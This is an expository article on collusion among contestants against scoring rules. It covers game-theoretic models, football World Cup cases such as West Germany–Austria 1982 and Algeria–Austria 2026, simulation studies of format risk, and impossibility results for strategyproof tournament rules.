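# Collusion among contestants against a competition's scoring rules

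## What counts as collusion in a competition

Collusion in a competition is coordination among contestants who should compete independently that raises their scores and harms other contestants or makes the scores a worse measure of what the competition is meant to test. The contestants can be people, teams, computer programs or AI models. The evaluator is whoever sets the rules and interprets the results, such as a football league, the host of a data-science contest or the developers of an AI benchmark. Every evaluator uses a scoring rule, a formula that turns results into points, ranks, prizes or qualification, and usually treats the outcome as evidence of skill. If a contestant finishes first because a rival agreed to lose, the result is weak evidence of the winner's skill. An honest contestant may also drop a place or be eliminated without having played any worse.

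Published definitions of collusion differ in strictness. Riot Games' *Teamfight Tactics Global Player Policy & TFT Paris Open Rulebook* (2025), which governs tournaments in one of the company's strategy games, defines collusion as any agreement among two or more players to disadvantage their opponents. Its examples include going easy on each other, agreeing in advance to split the prize money, exchanging signals and losing a game for compensation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from a looser definition common in economics: a coordinated deviation from rules or norms that benefits the participants at the expense of others.

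Riot's definition requires an agreement, so it excludes contestants who coordinate without one. The economists' definition requires a rule or norm to deviate from, and evaluators do not always write one down. *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games* describes how Murdoch and Zieliński won a Cambridge programming contest by collusion that the rules did not explicitly prohibit. A safer test is whether the evaluator was relying on the contestants to act independently.

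### Cases that resemble collusion

Collusion requires a partner, so a contestant who exploits a rule alone does not collude. Riot Games' *Esports Global Code of Conduct* (2023) lists "exploiting", the intentional use of a bug in the game, as a separate offence. A team that loses on purpose to get an easier opponent in the next round is also acting alone, and the code covers this by banning intentional underperformance.

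Permitted teamwork is coordination that the evaluator has already allowed for. In contract bridge, which is played between two pairs, partners may tell each other about their cards through their bids. Murdoch and Zieliński explain that partners may not communicate in any other way, and that a player must answer truthfully when opponents ask what a partner's bid means. Some machine-learning contests let rival teams merge. In both cases the teammates share one score, and the evaluator knows whose work it reflects.

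Match-fixing for gamblers is harder to separate from collusion against the scoring rules. The Council of Europe's *Typology of Sports Manipulations* (2023) sorts manipulations partly by who instigates them. In one example, a crime group bribes a tennis player to lose the first set and bets on the outcome. The opponent may know nothing about it, and the profit comes from the betting market, so changing the points system would not remove the motive. Another category covers participants who act alone or by mutual agreement, and collusion among contestants mostly falls there. But that category also includes fixes made for betting profits, such as the typology's example of two darts players who agree on a winner and then bet on the match. Riot Games bans manipulation whether the aim is money, sporting advantage or anything else, but the source of the profit matters a great deal to an evaluator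 who wants to repair a scoring rule.

A result can suit both sides without collusion. Suppose two football teams will both advance if they draw, and they draw. Each may have independently chosen to play cautiously because it had more to lose from conceding a goal than to gain from scoring one. The standings gave the teams a chance to collude, and a dull final half-hour would look like collusion, but neither proves it. Proof requires something more, such as a message, a confession or a pattern that innocent play cannot plausibly explain.

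### Where the joint gain comes from

In some two-player competitions, the players cannot both gain by colluding. A single game of chess, with one point for a win, half for a draw and nothing for a loss, always gives the players one point in total, so one player's gain is the other's loss whatever they agree. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum, because subtracting half a point from each player's score makes the scores add up to zero. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that in finite two-player games of this kind, each player has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In principle, a player therefore has no need to adapt to the opponent, and the evaluator gets a clean measure of performance. A bribe or a second competition can still let both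 players gain from a deal, but then the payoffs no longer sum to zero.

With three players, two can gain by colluding against the third, even if the payoffs still add up to a constant. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had already seen that three players can form coalitions. Hughes and colleagues give a small example called Matching, in which three players each choose one of two actions, say heads or tails. If all three match, each gets a third of a point. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half a point each. Suppose the third player always chooses heads. The other two get a third of a point each if they also choose heads, but half a point each if they both switch to tails, and their gain comes entirely from the third player's share.

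The same thing happens in a league. Suppose three equally good players, A, B and C, play each other twice, for six games in all. If everyone plays honestly, every game ends in a draw. The table shows their totals when a win is worth two points and when it is worth three. In both cases, a draw is worth one point and a loss nothing.

| What happens | Points for A, B, C (win = 2) | Points for A, B, C (win = 3) |
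|---|---|---|
| All six games are drawn | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| C throws both games against A | 6, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 2 |
| A and C each throw one game to the other | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 5 |

B's results are identical in every row. When C throws both games, A wins the league and C finishes last, so C will want a side payment in return, such as a share of the prize or a later favour. Murdoch and Zieliński work out the general case for a league in which each pair meets once. A player with *c* helpers finishes ahead of an equally strong outsider by *c* times the difference in points between a win and a draw, so one helper is enough to break a tie at the top.

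The last row shows the effect of the scoring rule. With two points for a win, trading victories gains A and C nothing, because every game awards two points in total however it ends. With three points for a win, a decisive game awards three points in total and a draw only two, so both partners overtake B and neither has to compensate the other. English football's Premier League uses the three-point rule, which *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes as a measure to discourage ties. The rule gives teams a reason to play for a win, but it also makes a pair of traded wins worth more than a pair of draws.

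Collusion needs only two contestants if the evaluator rewards absolute scores, for example by paying each contestant for the points it collects, because both totals can then rise together. A qualification line has a similar effect. A team that only needs to finish in the top two loses nothing by giving away points it doesn't need to qualify. Two opponents who both need a draw share an interest in getting one, and the draw harms a team that is not playing in their match.

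The format also affects how easily contestants can collude. The league above is a round robin, in which every contestant meets every other, so a helper only has to play normally against outsiders and lose to the right partner. In a knockout, the loser of each match goes out, so a helper has far fewer chances to pass on an advantage. Collusion can still work, as Murdoch and Zieliński show with four players. Alice and Bob are equals who both beat Carol and lose to Dave, while Carol beats Dave. Alice meets Carol first, the winner meets Dave, and the winner of that match meets Bob. If everyone plays to win, Alice beats Carol, then Dave beats Alice and Bob and wins the title. If Alice deliberately loses to Carol, Carol eliminates Dave and Bob beats Carol in the final. The colluders need to know in advance who beats whom.

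### Why partners cheat, and what stops them

A joint gain does not make partners trustworthy. The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. These are the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
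|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

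Players can sustain cooperation when a game is repeated, because each can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, and after every round there is a probability *δ* of another one. A player who always cooperates earns 3/(1 − *δ*) points on average. A player who defects gets 5 points at once and 1 per round from then on, for an average total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *δ* is one half or more.

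Cooperation requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod's first tournament had a fixed length of 200 rounds. For the second, he announced a 0.346% chance that the game would end after each move, which puts *δ* above 0.99. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, report that he actually drew a few match lengths in advance and didn't tell the entrants what they were. Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both tournaments. When Knight and colleagues ran the second tournament's surviving code 25,000 times, Tit for Tat came first in 63% of the runs.

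Whether cooperation corrupts a ranking depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Few people would call the programs that cooperated in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments colluders, because Axelrod was studying cooperation and ranked entries by total points, so mutual cooperation was part of what he wanted to measure. When Rapoport and colleagues re-ranked the first tournament by matches won, Tit for Tat fell from first place to last, because it can never outscore its opponent in a match.

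The same behaviour is a familiar problem among sellers. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) consider firms that sell an identical product at a high price and share the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which a price war wipes out everyone's profit. Two firms can sustain the high price if *δ*, the weight a firm puts on next period's profit compared with today's, is at least 1/2. With *n* firms, *δ* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. The threshold rises because each extra firm reduces the share each one earns by colluding and increases what it can gain by undercutting. The punishment for undercutting must also cost the cheating firm more than it gained, and the other firms must find it in their own interest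 to carry it out when the time comes.

Collusion is explicit when it rests on communication or a prior agreement, and tacit when each side's response to the other's conduct is enough to sustain it. In *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, Paul de Bijl, chief economist of the Dutch competition authority, illustrates tacit collusion with two ice-cream sellers on a beach. Each sees the other's price every day and learns that a cut today brings a cut from the rival tomorrow. Prices can then settle above the competitive level without the sellers talking, agreeing, or even intending to coordinate. European and Dutch law prohibit agreements and concerted practices, so this conduct is legal, although buyers pay more just as they would under a cartel.

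Real cases can be hard to classify as one or the other. *Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2021) discusses a German auction of ten blocks of radio spectrum in which every new bid had to exceed the current one by at least 10%. The phone company Mannesmann opened with 20 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 18.18 million on blocks 6 to 10. Raising 18.18 million by 10% gives about 20 million, which is what its rival T-Mobile then bid on blocks 6 to 10. The bidding stopped there, with five blocks each. Mannesmann's opening bids may have been an offer to split the spectrum, made entirely through moves that looked legitimate.

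### What colluders have to solve

Colluders therefore need more than a generous scoring rule. They must find a joint gain, recognise their partners, keep them loyal and stay hidden.

The size of the joint gain depends on the rules and on the other contestants. In the three-player league, C's two thrown games put A in first place only because B is no stronger than A. If B were much better, they might get A only second place. When only one partner can win, the partners also have to agree on who it will be and how to divide the proceeds.

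Recognising a partner is easy for two people who know each other and can talk, but harder for programs that meet anonymously. Murdoch and Zieliński point out that a helper that mistakes an outsider for its partner deliberately loses a game to a competitor, and a helper that recognises its partner too late can no longer change the result.

Staying loyal to a partner is again a prisoner's dilemma, and both greed and fear can threaten that loyalty. In the Matching game, a player who switches to tails while the partner stays with heads gets nothing, so fear of being left alone can keep both at a third of a point. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games and found that in 54% of them a stubborn third player could put the other two in a similar dilemma. Standard learning algorithms handled Matching badly, and from almost any starting point the two potential allies ended up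 copying the stubborn player. Repeated meetings help if partners can see what each other did and punish disloyalty. A player who throws a game in a one-off tournament has no such protection, because they have already lost by the time the winner decides whether to share the prize.

Keeping collusion secret can conflict with making it work. Idowu and colleagues list close monitoring inside the group and weak monitoring from outside among the conditions in which collusion thrives, but the signals and payments that reassure a partner can also give an investigator evidence. Even colluders who leave no messages have to produce the results they agreed on, and those results can look suspicious. Murdoch and Zieliński suggest that an expert who suspects thrown games should look for players with exceptionally bad luck.

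## When one result suits both opponents

When teams only need to finish above a qualification line, two opponents can aim for the same result if it sends both of them through. In a typical football group, four teams play a round robin and the top two advance. Devriesere, Goossens and Spieksma (2025), in *Beyond Round Robin*, call a match collusive when both teams still have something at stake and some result guarantees each its best remaining prize. That result is either a draw or a narrow defeat that still lets the losing team advance. The term describes the teams' incentives, which they may not act on.

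### West Germany against Austria, 1982

In the most notorious case, a narrow defeat suited the losing team as well as the winner. At the 1982 World Cup in Spain, West Germany lost 2–1 to Algeria and beat Chile 4–1, while Austria beat Chile 1–0 and Algeria 2–0. Algeria played its last group match on 24 June, beating Chile 3–2. West Germany and Austria met in Gijón the next day. A win was worth two points, and goal difference separated teams level on points. *Fixing match-fixing* (Chater, Arrondel and colleagues, 2021) gives the table before kick-off.

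| Team | Matches played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | +3 |
| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Chile | 3 | 0 | −5 |

The possible results sort themselves as follows, with goal differences in brackets where they matter.

| Result in Gijón | Austria | West Germany | Algeria | Who advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria wins | 6 | 2 | 4 | Austria, Algeria |
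| Draw | 5 | 3 | 4 | Austria, Algeria |
| West Germany wins 1–0 | 4 (+2) | 4 (+3) | 4 (0) | West Germany, Austria |
| West Germany wins 2–0 | 4 (+1) | 4 (+4) | 4 (0) | West Germany, Austria |
| West Germany wins 3–0 | 4 (0) | 4 (+5) | 4 (0) | West Germany, Algeria |

At 3–0, Algeria would have gone through because it had scored five goals to Austria's three. Chater and colleagues note that the same opportunity would have existed if a win had earned three points instead of two.

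West Germany scored after ten minutes, and both teams then almost stopped playing for the remaining 80 while the crowd booed. Both had reason to do this without an agreement. A second goal would not have improved West Germany's chances of advancing, and an Austrian equaliser would have eliminated it. Austria was safe unless it conceded two more goals, so it had little reason to take risks either. *Risk of Collusion* (Guyon, 2020) describes this as a common form of tacit collusion, in which two teams satisfied with the score barely attack each other. Ordinary caution does not easily explain 80 minutes of inactivity, but the inactivity alone cannot show whether the teams had talked. Algeria protested to FIFA, football's world governing body, without success.

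Because Algeria had finished its matches the day before, West Germany and Austria knew exactly which scores would send them both through. If Algeria had been playing Chile at the same time, Austria would have risked elimination by losing 1–0. Algeria's goal difference before the Chile match was −1, so a three-goal win would have raised it to +2, level with Austria's, and Algeria would have advanced on goals scored. West Germany would not have known whether it needed to win, because a draw would have been enough if Algeria failed to beat Chile.

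### What simultaneous matches leave open

FIFA responded by scheduling the last two matches in each group at the same time. Teams no longer know the other result before they play, but some standings make a draw safe whatever happens in the other match. If two teams have four points each and the others have one each, a draw between the leaders takes both to five, while the others can reach at most four. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, list 15 possible combinations of points and remaining fixtures in a group where two teams advance, and only this one contains a collusive match. Germany and the United States met in this position in 2014.

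Teams also learn the other score while they play. In 2018, Japan was losing 1–0 to Poland, which was already out, when Senegal conceded a goal in the parallel match. That left Japan and Senegal level on points, goal difference and goals scored, with Japan ahead because it had fewer yellow cards. Guyon reports that Japan and Poland then stopped attacking. A Senegal goal would have eliminated Japan, so simultaneous play had at least made the arrangement risky.

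Denmark and France drew 0–0 at the same tournament, which guaranteed Denmark's place in the next round. Guyon calls the match tacit collusion. Csató and Gyimesi classify it differently, because France had already qualified and only Denmark had anything at stake. Denmark's coach said his team would have been "stupid to open up a lot of space" against such good counterattackers, which is a sound reason to defend whether or not the opponent cooperates.

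Evidence that opponents communicated is rarer. Peru and Colombia drew 1–1 in a World Cup qualifier in October 2017, a score that benefited both. Guyon cites a newspaper report that Colombia's captain, Radamel Falcao, admitted discussing a draw with opponents during the match. If the report is right, the players colluded explicitly, though they may not have planned to before kick-off.

### Algeria against Austria, 2026

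The 2026 World Cup was the first with 48 teams. FIFA divided them into 12 groups of four and let the eight best third-placed teams join the top two from each group. Comparing third-placed teams across groups brings back the information problem of 1982. A group's last matches are played at the same time, but the groups finish at different times, so teams in a late group can know exactly what they need to advance in third place, when third-placed teams in earlier groups can no longer improve their results.

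Iran was waiting on 27 June, when Algeria met Austria in Kansas City. Their group stood as follows before the last round.

| Team | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 6 | +5 |
| Austria | 3 | 0 |
| Algeria | 3 | −2 |
| Jordan | 0 | −3 |

A draw would give Austria and Algeria four points each, more than Jordan could reach and enough for both to advance. If either team won, the loser would be eliminated and Iran would take the last third-place berth, according to *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw* (Skretta, 2026). A draw would send both teams through whatever happened between Argentina and Jordan, so playing that match at the same time did not protect Iran.

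The extra qualifying place made a draw good for both teams. Under the old rule, with only two teams advancing, a draw from the same standings would have sent Austria through on goal difference and eliminated Algeria, so Algeria would have had to attack.

Prothom Alo's *Algeria, Austria draw to advance in World Cup, Iran eliminated* (2026) describes speculation before the match that both teams would try to avoid second place, because the runner-up would face Spain, one of the favourites. Both managers dismissed any suggestion of a rigged match. Austria led twice and Algeria equalised twice, the second time on the hour. According to the same report, both teams then played cautiously in the closing stages, knowing that a point was enough. Riyad Mahrez put Algeria 3–2 ahead in the 93rd minute, and Sasa Kalajdzic equalised for Austria in the 96th. Both teams advanced and Iran went out.

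Mahrez's goal is evidence against a firm agreement to draw. Algeria was already going through at 2–2, and a win would have eliminated Austria. Europe Sun's *Austria get last-minute equalizer vs. Algeria to reach round of 32* points out that a win would also have given Algeria a match against Spain. After the draw, it faced Switzerland instead. If Algeria had agreed to draw, it had strong reasons not to score, although a single player could have broken the agreement.

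The goal is weaker evidence of how the teams were playing in the minutes before it. The Namibian's *Algeria and Austria reach World Cup knockouts after 3-3 thriller* (2026) describes Algeria passing the ball around midfield until Houssem Aouar found Mahrez. A forward may take a chance even when his team is not looking for one. Kalajdzic's equaliser is even weaker evidence of intent, because Austria was seconds from elimination and would have chased a goal with or without an understanding. The Austrian midfielder Marcel Sabitzer called the ending "weird" and said that with a draw "you think you go through". He plainly knew what a draw was worth, but neither that nor the slow spell proves an agreement. Iran's loss would have been the same if both teams had attacked throughout and drawn.

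### Counting the chances

Researchers estimate how often such situations arise by simulating tournaments or calculating probabilities. Their numbers depend heavily on what they count.

Guyon studied the format that FIFA first chose for 2026, with 16 groups of three and two teams advancing from each. One team (A) must sit out the last match, between B and C, so the group's last games cannot be simultaneous. Guyon counts a risk whenever some result between B and C would send both through and eliminate A. If A has a draw and a loss, any draw between B and C eliminates it. If A has two draws, a high-scoring draw leaves all three teams level on points and goal difference, with B and C ahead on goals scored. If A has a win and a loss, there is a risk whenever its goal difference is zero or worse. For example, if A beats B 1–0 and loses 2–0 to C, and B then beats C 1–0, all three have three points,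 but C's goal difference is +1, B's is 0 and A's is −1. C wins the group despite losing its last match, which Guyon calls an aggravated risk.

For three equally strong teams, let *p* be the probability that a given team wins a given match, and let *q* be the probability that A's goal difference is zero or worse if it has a win and a loss. The probability of a risky last match is then

1 − 2*p* + 2*qp*².

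The first part, 1 − 2*p*, covers the two situations in which A has at least one draw and no win. With *p* = 3/8 and *q* = 0.6, the total is about 42% per group, which makes at least one risky match among 16 groups almost certain. Guyon also tried unequal teams, using invented but plausible probabilities. The risk was about 15% per group if the strongest team played the first two matches and around 50% otherwise. That amounts to 2.3 risky groups per tournament in the first case and about eight in the second. These figures are better evidence of how much the match order matters than of the exact risk.

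Chater and colleagues built a more general simulation, calibrated on World Cups from 1998 onward. They measured each team's strength by its Elo rating, which rises and falls with the team's results. In the simplest version of their model, the number of goals a team scores follows a Poisson distribution, with an average proportional to the team's share of the two teams' combined ratings. They called a last-round match collusive if some result suits both teams and neither is indifferent, stakeless if at least one team is indifferent, and competitive otherwise. The order of matches mattered a great deal, but changing the points for a win did not, as long as a win still earned more than a draw and a draw more than a loss.

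Chater and colleagues' estimates for groups of four with third-place qualification need caution. Csató and Gyimesi (2025), in *Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups*, object that they fitted the model to 32-team tournaments and calculated only the worst case, the last group to play, whose teams know exactly what a third-placed team needs. That biases the estimate of average risk upward, although the worst case describes the position of Algeria and Austria rather well.

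Csató and Gyimesi's 2026 paper replaces the guaranteed result with probabilities. For each team, they compare how much a win would raise its chance of qualifying, relative to a 0–0 draw, with how much a defeat would lower it. If neither change exceeds two percentage points, they treat the team as indifferent. Otherwise, the team should defend if the loss is larger than the gain. They call a match "defensive" if both teams should defend.

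Argentina's match against Poland in 2022 shows the difference. No result guaranteed both teams a place, because even if they drew, a Saudi Arabian win over Mexico would eliminate one of them. The older method therefore classifies the match as competitive. In the simulations, though, a win would have raised Argentina's chance of qualifying by about 28 percentage points and a defeat would have cut it by about 72. Winning would not have improved Poland's chance, while losing would have cut it by about 69 points, so both teams had good reason to protect a 0–0 draw.

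Of the 64,000 simulated last-round matches based on the World Cups from 2010 to 2022, 1.1% were collusive in the strict sense and 3.1% were defensive. For the 2026 format, about 4.7% were defensive. Because that format also has 24 last-round matches instead of 16, the expected number of defensive matches per tournament rises from about 0.5 to 1.1.

The share of matches that barely mattered to either team changed more, rising from less than 20% to almost 40%. Csató and Gyimesi attribute much of that increase to the weaker teams that the expansion brought in, because two teams now more often win their first two matches and leave little to play for.

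*Formats shape incentives*, a 2026 simulation by Medina that Csató and Gyimesi summarise, also found that uncompetitive last-round matches nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026. Medina attributes this mainly to third-place qualification and the new tie-breakers. "Uncompetitive" covers more than collusion, so the increase does not measure collusion alone. Medina also found that teams draw more often in practice when a draw benefits them. That suggests incentives affect play, but it does not show whether the teams shared an understanding or each decided to be careful.

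### Changing the order, the tie-breakers or the groups

Match order is the easiest thing to change. In a group of three, letting the strongest team play both its matches first makes it likely to have qualified before the last match, so the other two teams less often have a chance to eliminate it by colluding. This is unfair to the strongest team, which becomes the only possible victim. In groups of four, according to Devriesere and colleagues, Chater and colleagues found the fewest competitive matches when the two strongest teams met in the last round. Those teams are the most likely to be comfortably placed by then, so an evaluator can make more matches competitive by having them meet earlier.

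FIFA considered banning draws to reduce the risk of collusion. Guyon tested a rule that gives three points to the winner of a penalty shootout and none to the loser. In his moderately unequal groups, the risk fell from about 15% to 10% with the best match order and from about 50% to 33% otherwise. But aggravated risks became more common, and a team that had already secured first place could now lose the shootout on purpose to choose which of the other two to eliminate. Giving the shootout loser one point and the winner two did not remove that problem.

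Tie-breakers determine how much a team can still change in its last match. Goal difference counts every group match, whereas head-to-head rules first count only matches among the tied teams. At the 2004 European Championship, which used head-to-head results, a 2–2 draw sent both Denmark and Sweden through and eliminated Italy, however heavily it beat Bulgaria. Both teams appeared to attack freely, but the score still led to accusations of collusion. Csató (2022), in *How to avoid uncompetitive games*, concludes that goal difference is the better first tie-breaker. FIFA nevertheless switched to head-to-head results within groups for the 2026 World Cup, which Csató and Gyimesi estimate added 5.6 percentage points to the share of unimportant matches. Goal difference does not always prevent results that suit both teams, since it was the tie-breaker in Gijón. Algeria would have been eliminated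 there under a head-to-head rule too, because the 1–0 German win left Austria with a goal difference of +1, West Germany with 0 and Algeria with −1 in matches among the three tied teams.

A more radical proposal is to break ties at random and choose later fixtures in light of earlier results. In Stronka's 2024 paper, *Demonstration of the collusion risk mitigation effect of random tie-breaking and dynamic scheduling*, this reduces the number of risky matches from 5.5 to 0.26. A random tie-break helps because two teams can no longer be sure that a particular score eliminates the third, but luck can then determine who advances. Csató and Gyimesi's 2025 paper makes clear that both figures are for groups of three, so neither describes the tournament that FIFA held. Their 2026 paper, however, cites the figures just before describing FIFA's move to groups of four, and a reader could mistake them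 for the benefit of that move.

FIFA abandoned groups of three in March 2023, saying that the new format "mitigates the risk of collusion". Troyano (2023), in *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments*, accepts that groups of four carry less risk but argues that they have organisational disadvantages and some unfairness of their own. Guajardo and Krumer, in *Tournament design for a FIFA World Cup with 12 four-team groups*, warned that collusion was still possible under the approved format, and Algeria and Austria provided the example of this.

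Letting only group winners advance would remove most shared interests in a draw, but it would also leave more teams with nothing to play for. Organisers could instead keep third-place qualification and play all 24 last-round matches at once, so that no team would know before kick-off what a third-placed team needed to advance. Teams could still follow the other scores during play, as Japan did. Medina proposes advancing only the top two from each of the 12 groups and giving the eight best group winners a bye to the round of 16. Algeria could not have qualified in third place under this rule, so the draw in Kansas City would have lost its appeal. Teams in the late groups would still know what a group winner needed for a bye, but they could no longer use that knowledge to knock out a team that had already finished its group matches.

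## What a fair tournament rule can and cannot prevent

Each change to football's formats removed some opportunities for collusion but left or created others. Researchers have therefore asked whether any format could remove them all and still crown a deserving champion. This is impossible for a simple kind of tournament, and much of their later work examines how close an organiser can get.

### The model and the first impossibility

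The model is a single round robin of *n* teams with no ties. A tournament rule uses the full set of results to give each team a probability of winning the title. A knockout with a random bracket is also a tournament rule, because the results determine the share of possible brackets each team would win, and that share is its probability. A coalition is a group of teams that wants one of its members to win the title and does not care which. It can change only the results of matches between its own members.

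Researchers judge a rule by three properties. It is Condorcet consistent if a team that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) is certain to win the title. It is monotone if no team can raise its own chance by losing a match it could have won. The 2012 Olympic badminton tournament, a group stage followed by a knockout, was not monotone, and the organisers disqualified four pairs for trying to lose. A rule is non-manipulable up to *α* if no coalition of a given size can raise its members' combined chance of the title by more than *α*, which ranges from 0, where collusion never helps, to 1, where the rule offers no protection.

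Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed in *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (2009) that no rule without randomness can both be Condorcet consistent and prevent every pair of teams from gaining by colluding. In *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* (2010), Altman and Kleinberg extended the result to rules that use randomness.

Collusion is easy to prevent if the organiser gives up Condorcet consistency, the requirement that an undefeated team always wins the title. The organiser can pick one match at random and award the title to its winner. Two teams then gain nothing by fixing their match, since one of them wins it either way. But an undefeated team plays in only *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 matches, so its chance of the title is 2/*n*, or 20% in a league of ten. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof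 Tournament Rules*, doubted that any sport could deny an undefeated team the title. They kept Condorcet consistency and asked how small *α*, the most two teams can add to their joint chance of the title by fixing their match, could be.

### Why some pair can always gain a third

The lower limit comes from a cycle of three teams in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No team is undefeated, but reversing any one match creates an undefeated team. If C throws its match to A, for example, A has beaten both rivals and must win the title, so the combined chance that A or C wins becomes 1. The same is true of the other two pairs.

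Before any match is fixed, the combined chances of the three pairs add up to 2, because each team belongs to two pairs. At least one pair therefore starts with a combined chance of 2/3 or less, and gains at least 1/3 by fixing its match. This holds however the rule treats a cycle, so no tie-breaker or lottery can keep every pair's gain below 1/3. The same argument applies to larger tournaments if the other teams all lose to A, B and C.

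A knockout with a random draw achieves this limit exactly. With three teams, one gets a bye to the final, and the three possible draws are equally likely.

| First match | Bye | Champion if all play to win | Champion if C throws to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A v B | C | C | A |
| B v C | A | A | A |
| C v A | B | B | A |

The throw raises the pair's combined chance from 2/3 to 1. All the gain comes from the last draw, in which C would have beaten A and then lost to B. In the first draw, the throw only moves the title from one partner to the other.

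Schneider and colleagues' proof for larger knockouts generalises this count. Suppose J would beat I but is considering throwing the match. The throw can help only in draws where the two meet and J would later lose to somebody else. Let K be the last team in J's path that can beat it. Swapping sections of the bracket turns each such draw into two others in which the throw gains nothing. In one, J meets K before it can reach I. In the other, J and K trade places, so that if J does meet I, nobody left in its path can beat it. The swaps are chosen so that no draw is counted twice, so the throw can help in at most a third of all draws.

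The limit of 1/3 applies before anyone knows the draw. Once the organiser publishes it, two partners may know that they are in the third of draws where throwing a match raises their combined chance of winning the title from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the bracket as late as possible, though this inconveniences athletes and spectators.

League tables do much worse. Suppose *n* teams play for a title that goes to the team with the most wins, *n* is odd, and every team wins exactly half its matches. Whatever the tie-breaker, some pair of teams has a combined chance of at most 2/*n* of taking the title. If the winner of their match loses it on purpose instead, the other team becomes the sole leader and the pair's combined chance rises to 1. The gain is at least 1 − 2/*n*, which is 0.6 with five teams and about 0.9 with 21.

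The knockout's advantage comes with a less reliable ranking. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, note that Spain lost its opening match at the 2010 World Cup and went on to win the tournament, whereas a knockout would have eliminated it after that loss. A knockout can also crown a team even though a rival beat both it and every team it beat. Their alternative, Randomised King of the Hill, picks a team at random, removes it along with every team it defeated, and repeats until one remaining team has beaten all the others, at which point that team wins. This rule never crowns such an inferior team, and it still limits a colluding pair's gain to 1/3.

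### Larger coalitions

Larger groups can gain more. If 2*k* − 1 teams are arranged in a circle and each beats the next *k* − 1, any team can become undefeated if the *k* − 1 teams that beat it agree to lose. By the same averaging as before, some coalition of *k* teams can gain at least (*k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1). This bound is 1/3 for pairs and 2/5 for groups of three, and it approaches 1/2 as the coalition grows.

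Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule could always match this formula. Schvartzman and colleagues disproved this by showing that, with 1,878 teams, no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit every coalition of up to 939 teams to a gain of 1/2. A tournament that large is unlikely, but the result shows that small cases can be misleading, since Schvartzman and colleagues' own computer searches had found rules that met the 1/2 limit for tournaments of up to seven teams.

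They also built a rule that limits the gain of a coalition of any size to 2/3, by mixing two other rules. The first sets the probabilities so that any team, together with all the teams that beat it, has at least half the total. A coalition can then gain at most 1/2 by creating an undefeated team, although other manipulations might gain almost 1. The second rule picks an undefeated team if there is one and otherwise draws lots among all the teams. Under that rule, a coalition can gain only by creating an undefeated team, but the gain can be almost 1. If the organiser uses the first rule two-thirds of the time and the second the rest, neither kind of manipulation can gain more than 2/3. However, the mixture is not monotone, so a team may be able to help itself by losing, even without a partner.

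*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) presents a monotone rule with a limit of 1/2 for coalitions of three, which also keeps the best possible limit of 1/3 for pairs. The previous best for three was 31/60, or just under 52%. The rule looks for tournaments in which some team is close to being undefeated, and gives most of the probability to the few teams that could profit from making that team undefeated, because teams that already have a large chance of winning have less to gain by cheating. The best known lower limit for groups of three is 2/5, so a better rule may still exist.

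### What a partner is willing to give up

The results so far assume that a coalition cares only about its combined chance of winning. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) assumes instead that teams are somewhat selfish. A team throws a match only if the pair's combined gain is more than *λ* times the chance that the team itself gives up. If a throw would reduce a team's chance by five percentage points and *λ* is 2, its partner must gain more than 15 points, five to replace the loss and ten on top. At *λ* = 0, teams care only about their combined chance, as before. As *λ* grows without limit, teams become unwilling to give up any chance, and Altman and Kleinberg had already found Condorcet-consistent rules that leave such pairs with nothing to gain.

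The three-team cycle shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule can prevent collusion when *λ* is below 1. Each of the three possible throws lowers the loser's chance of winning the tournament to 0 and raises the winner's to 1. Across the three throws, the losers give up a total of 1 and the winners gain a total of 2. In at least one throw, therefore, the winner gains at least twice what the loser gives up, so the pair's combined chance rises by at least as much as the loser gives up.

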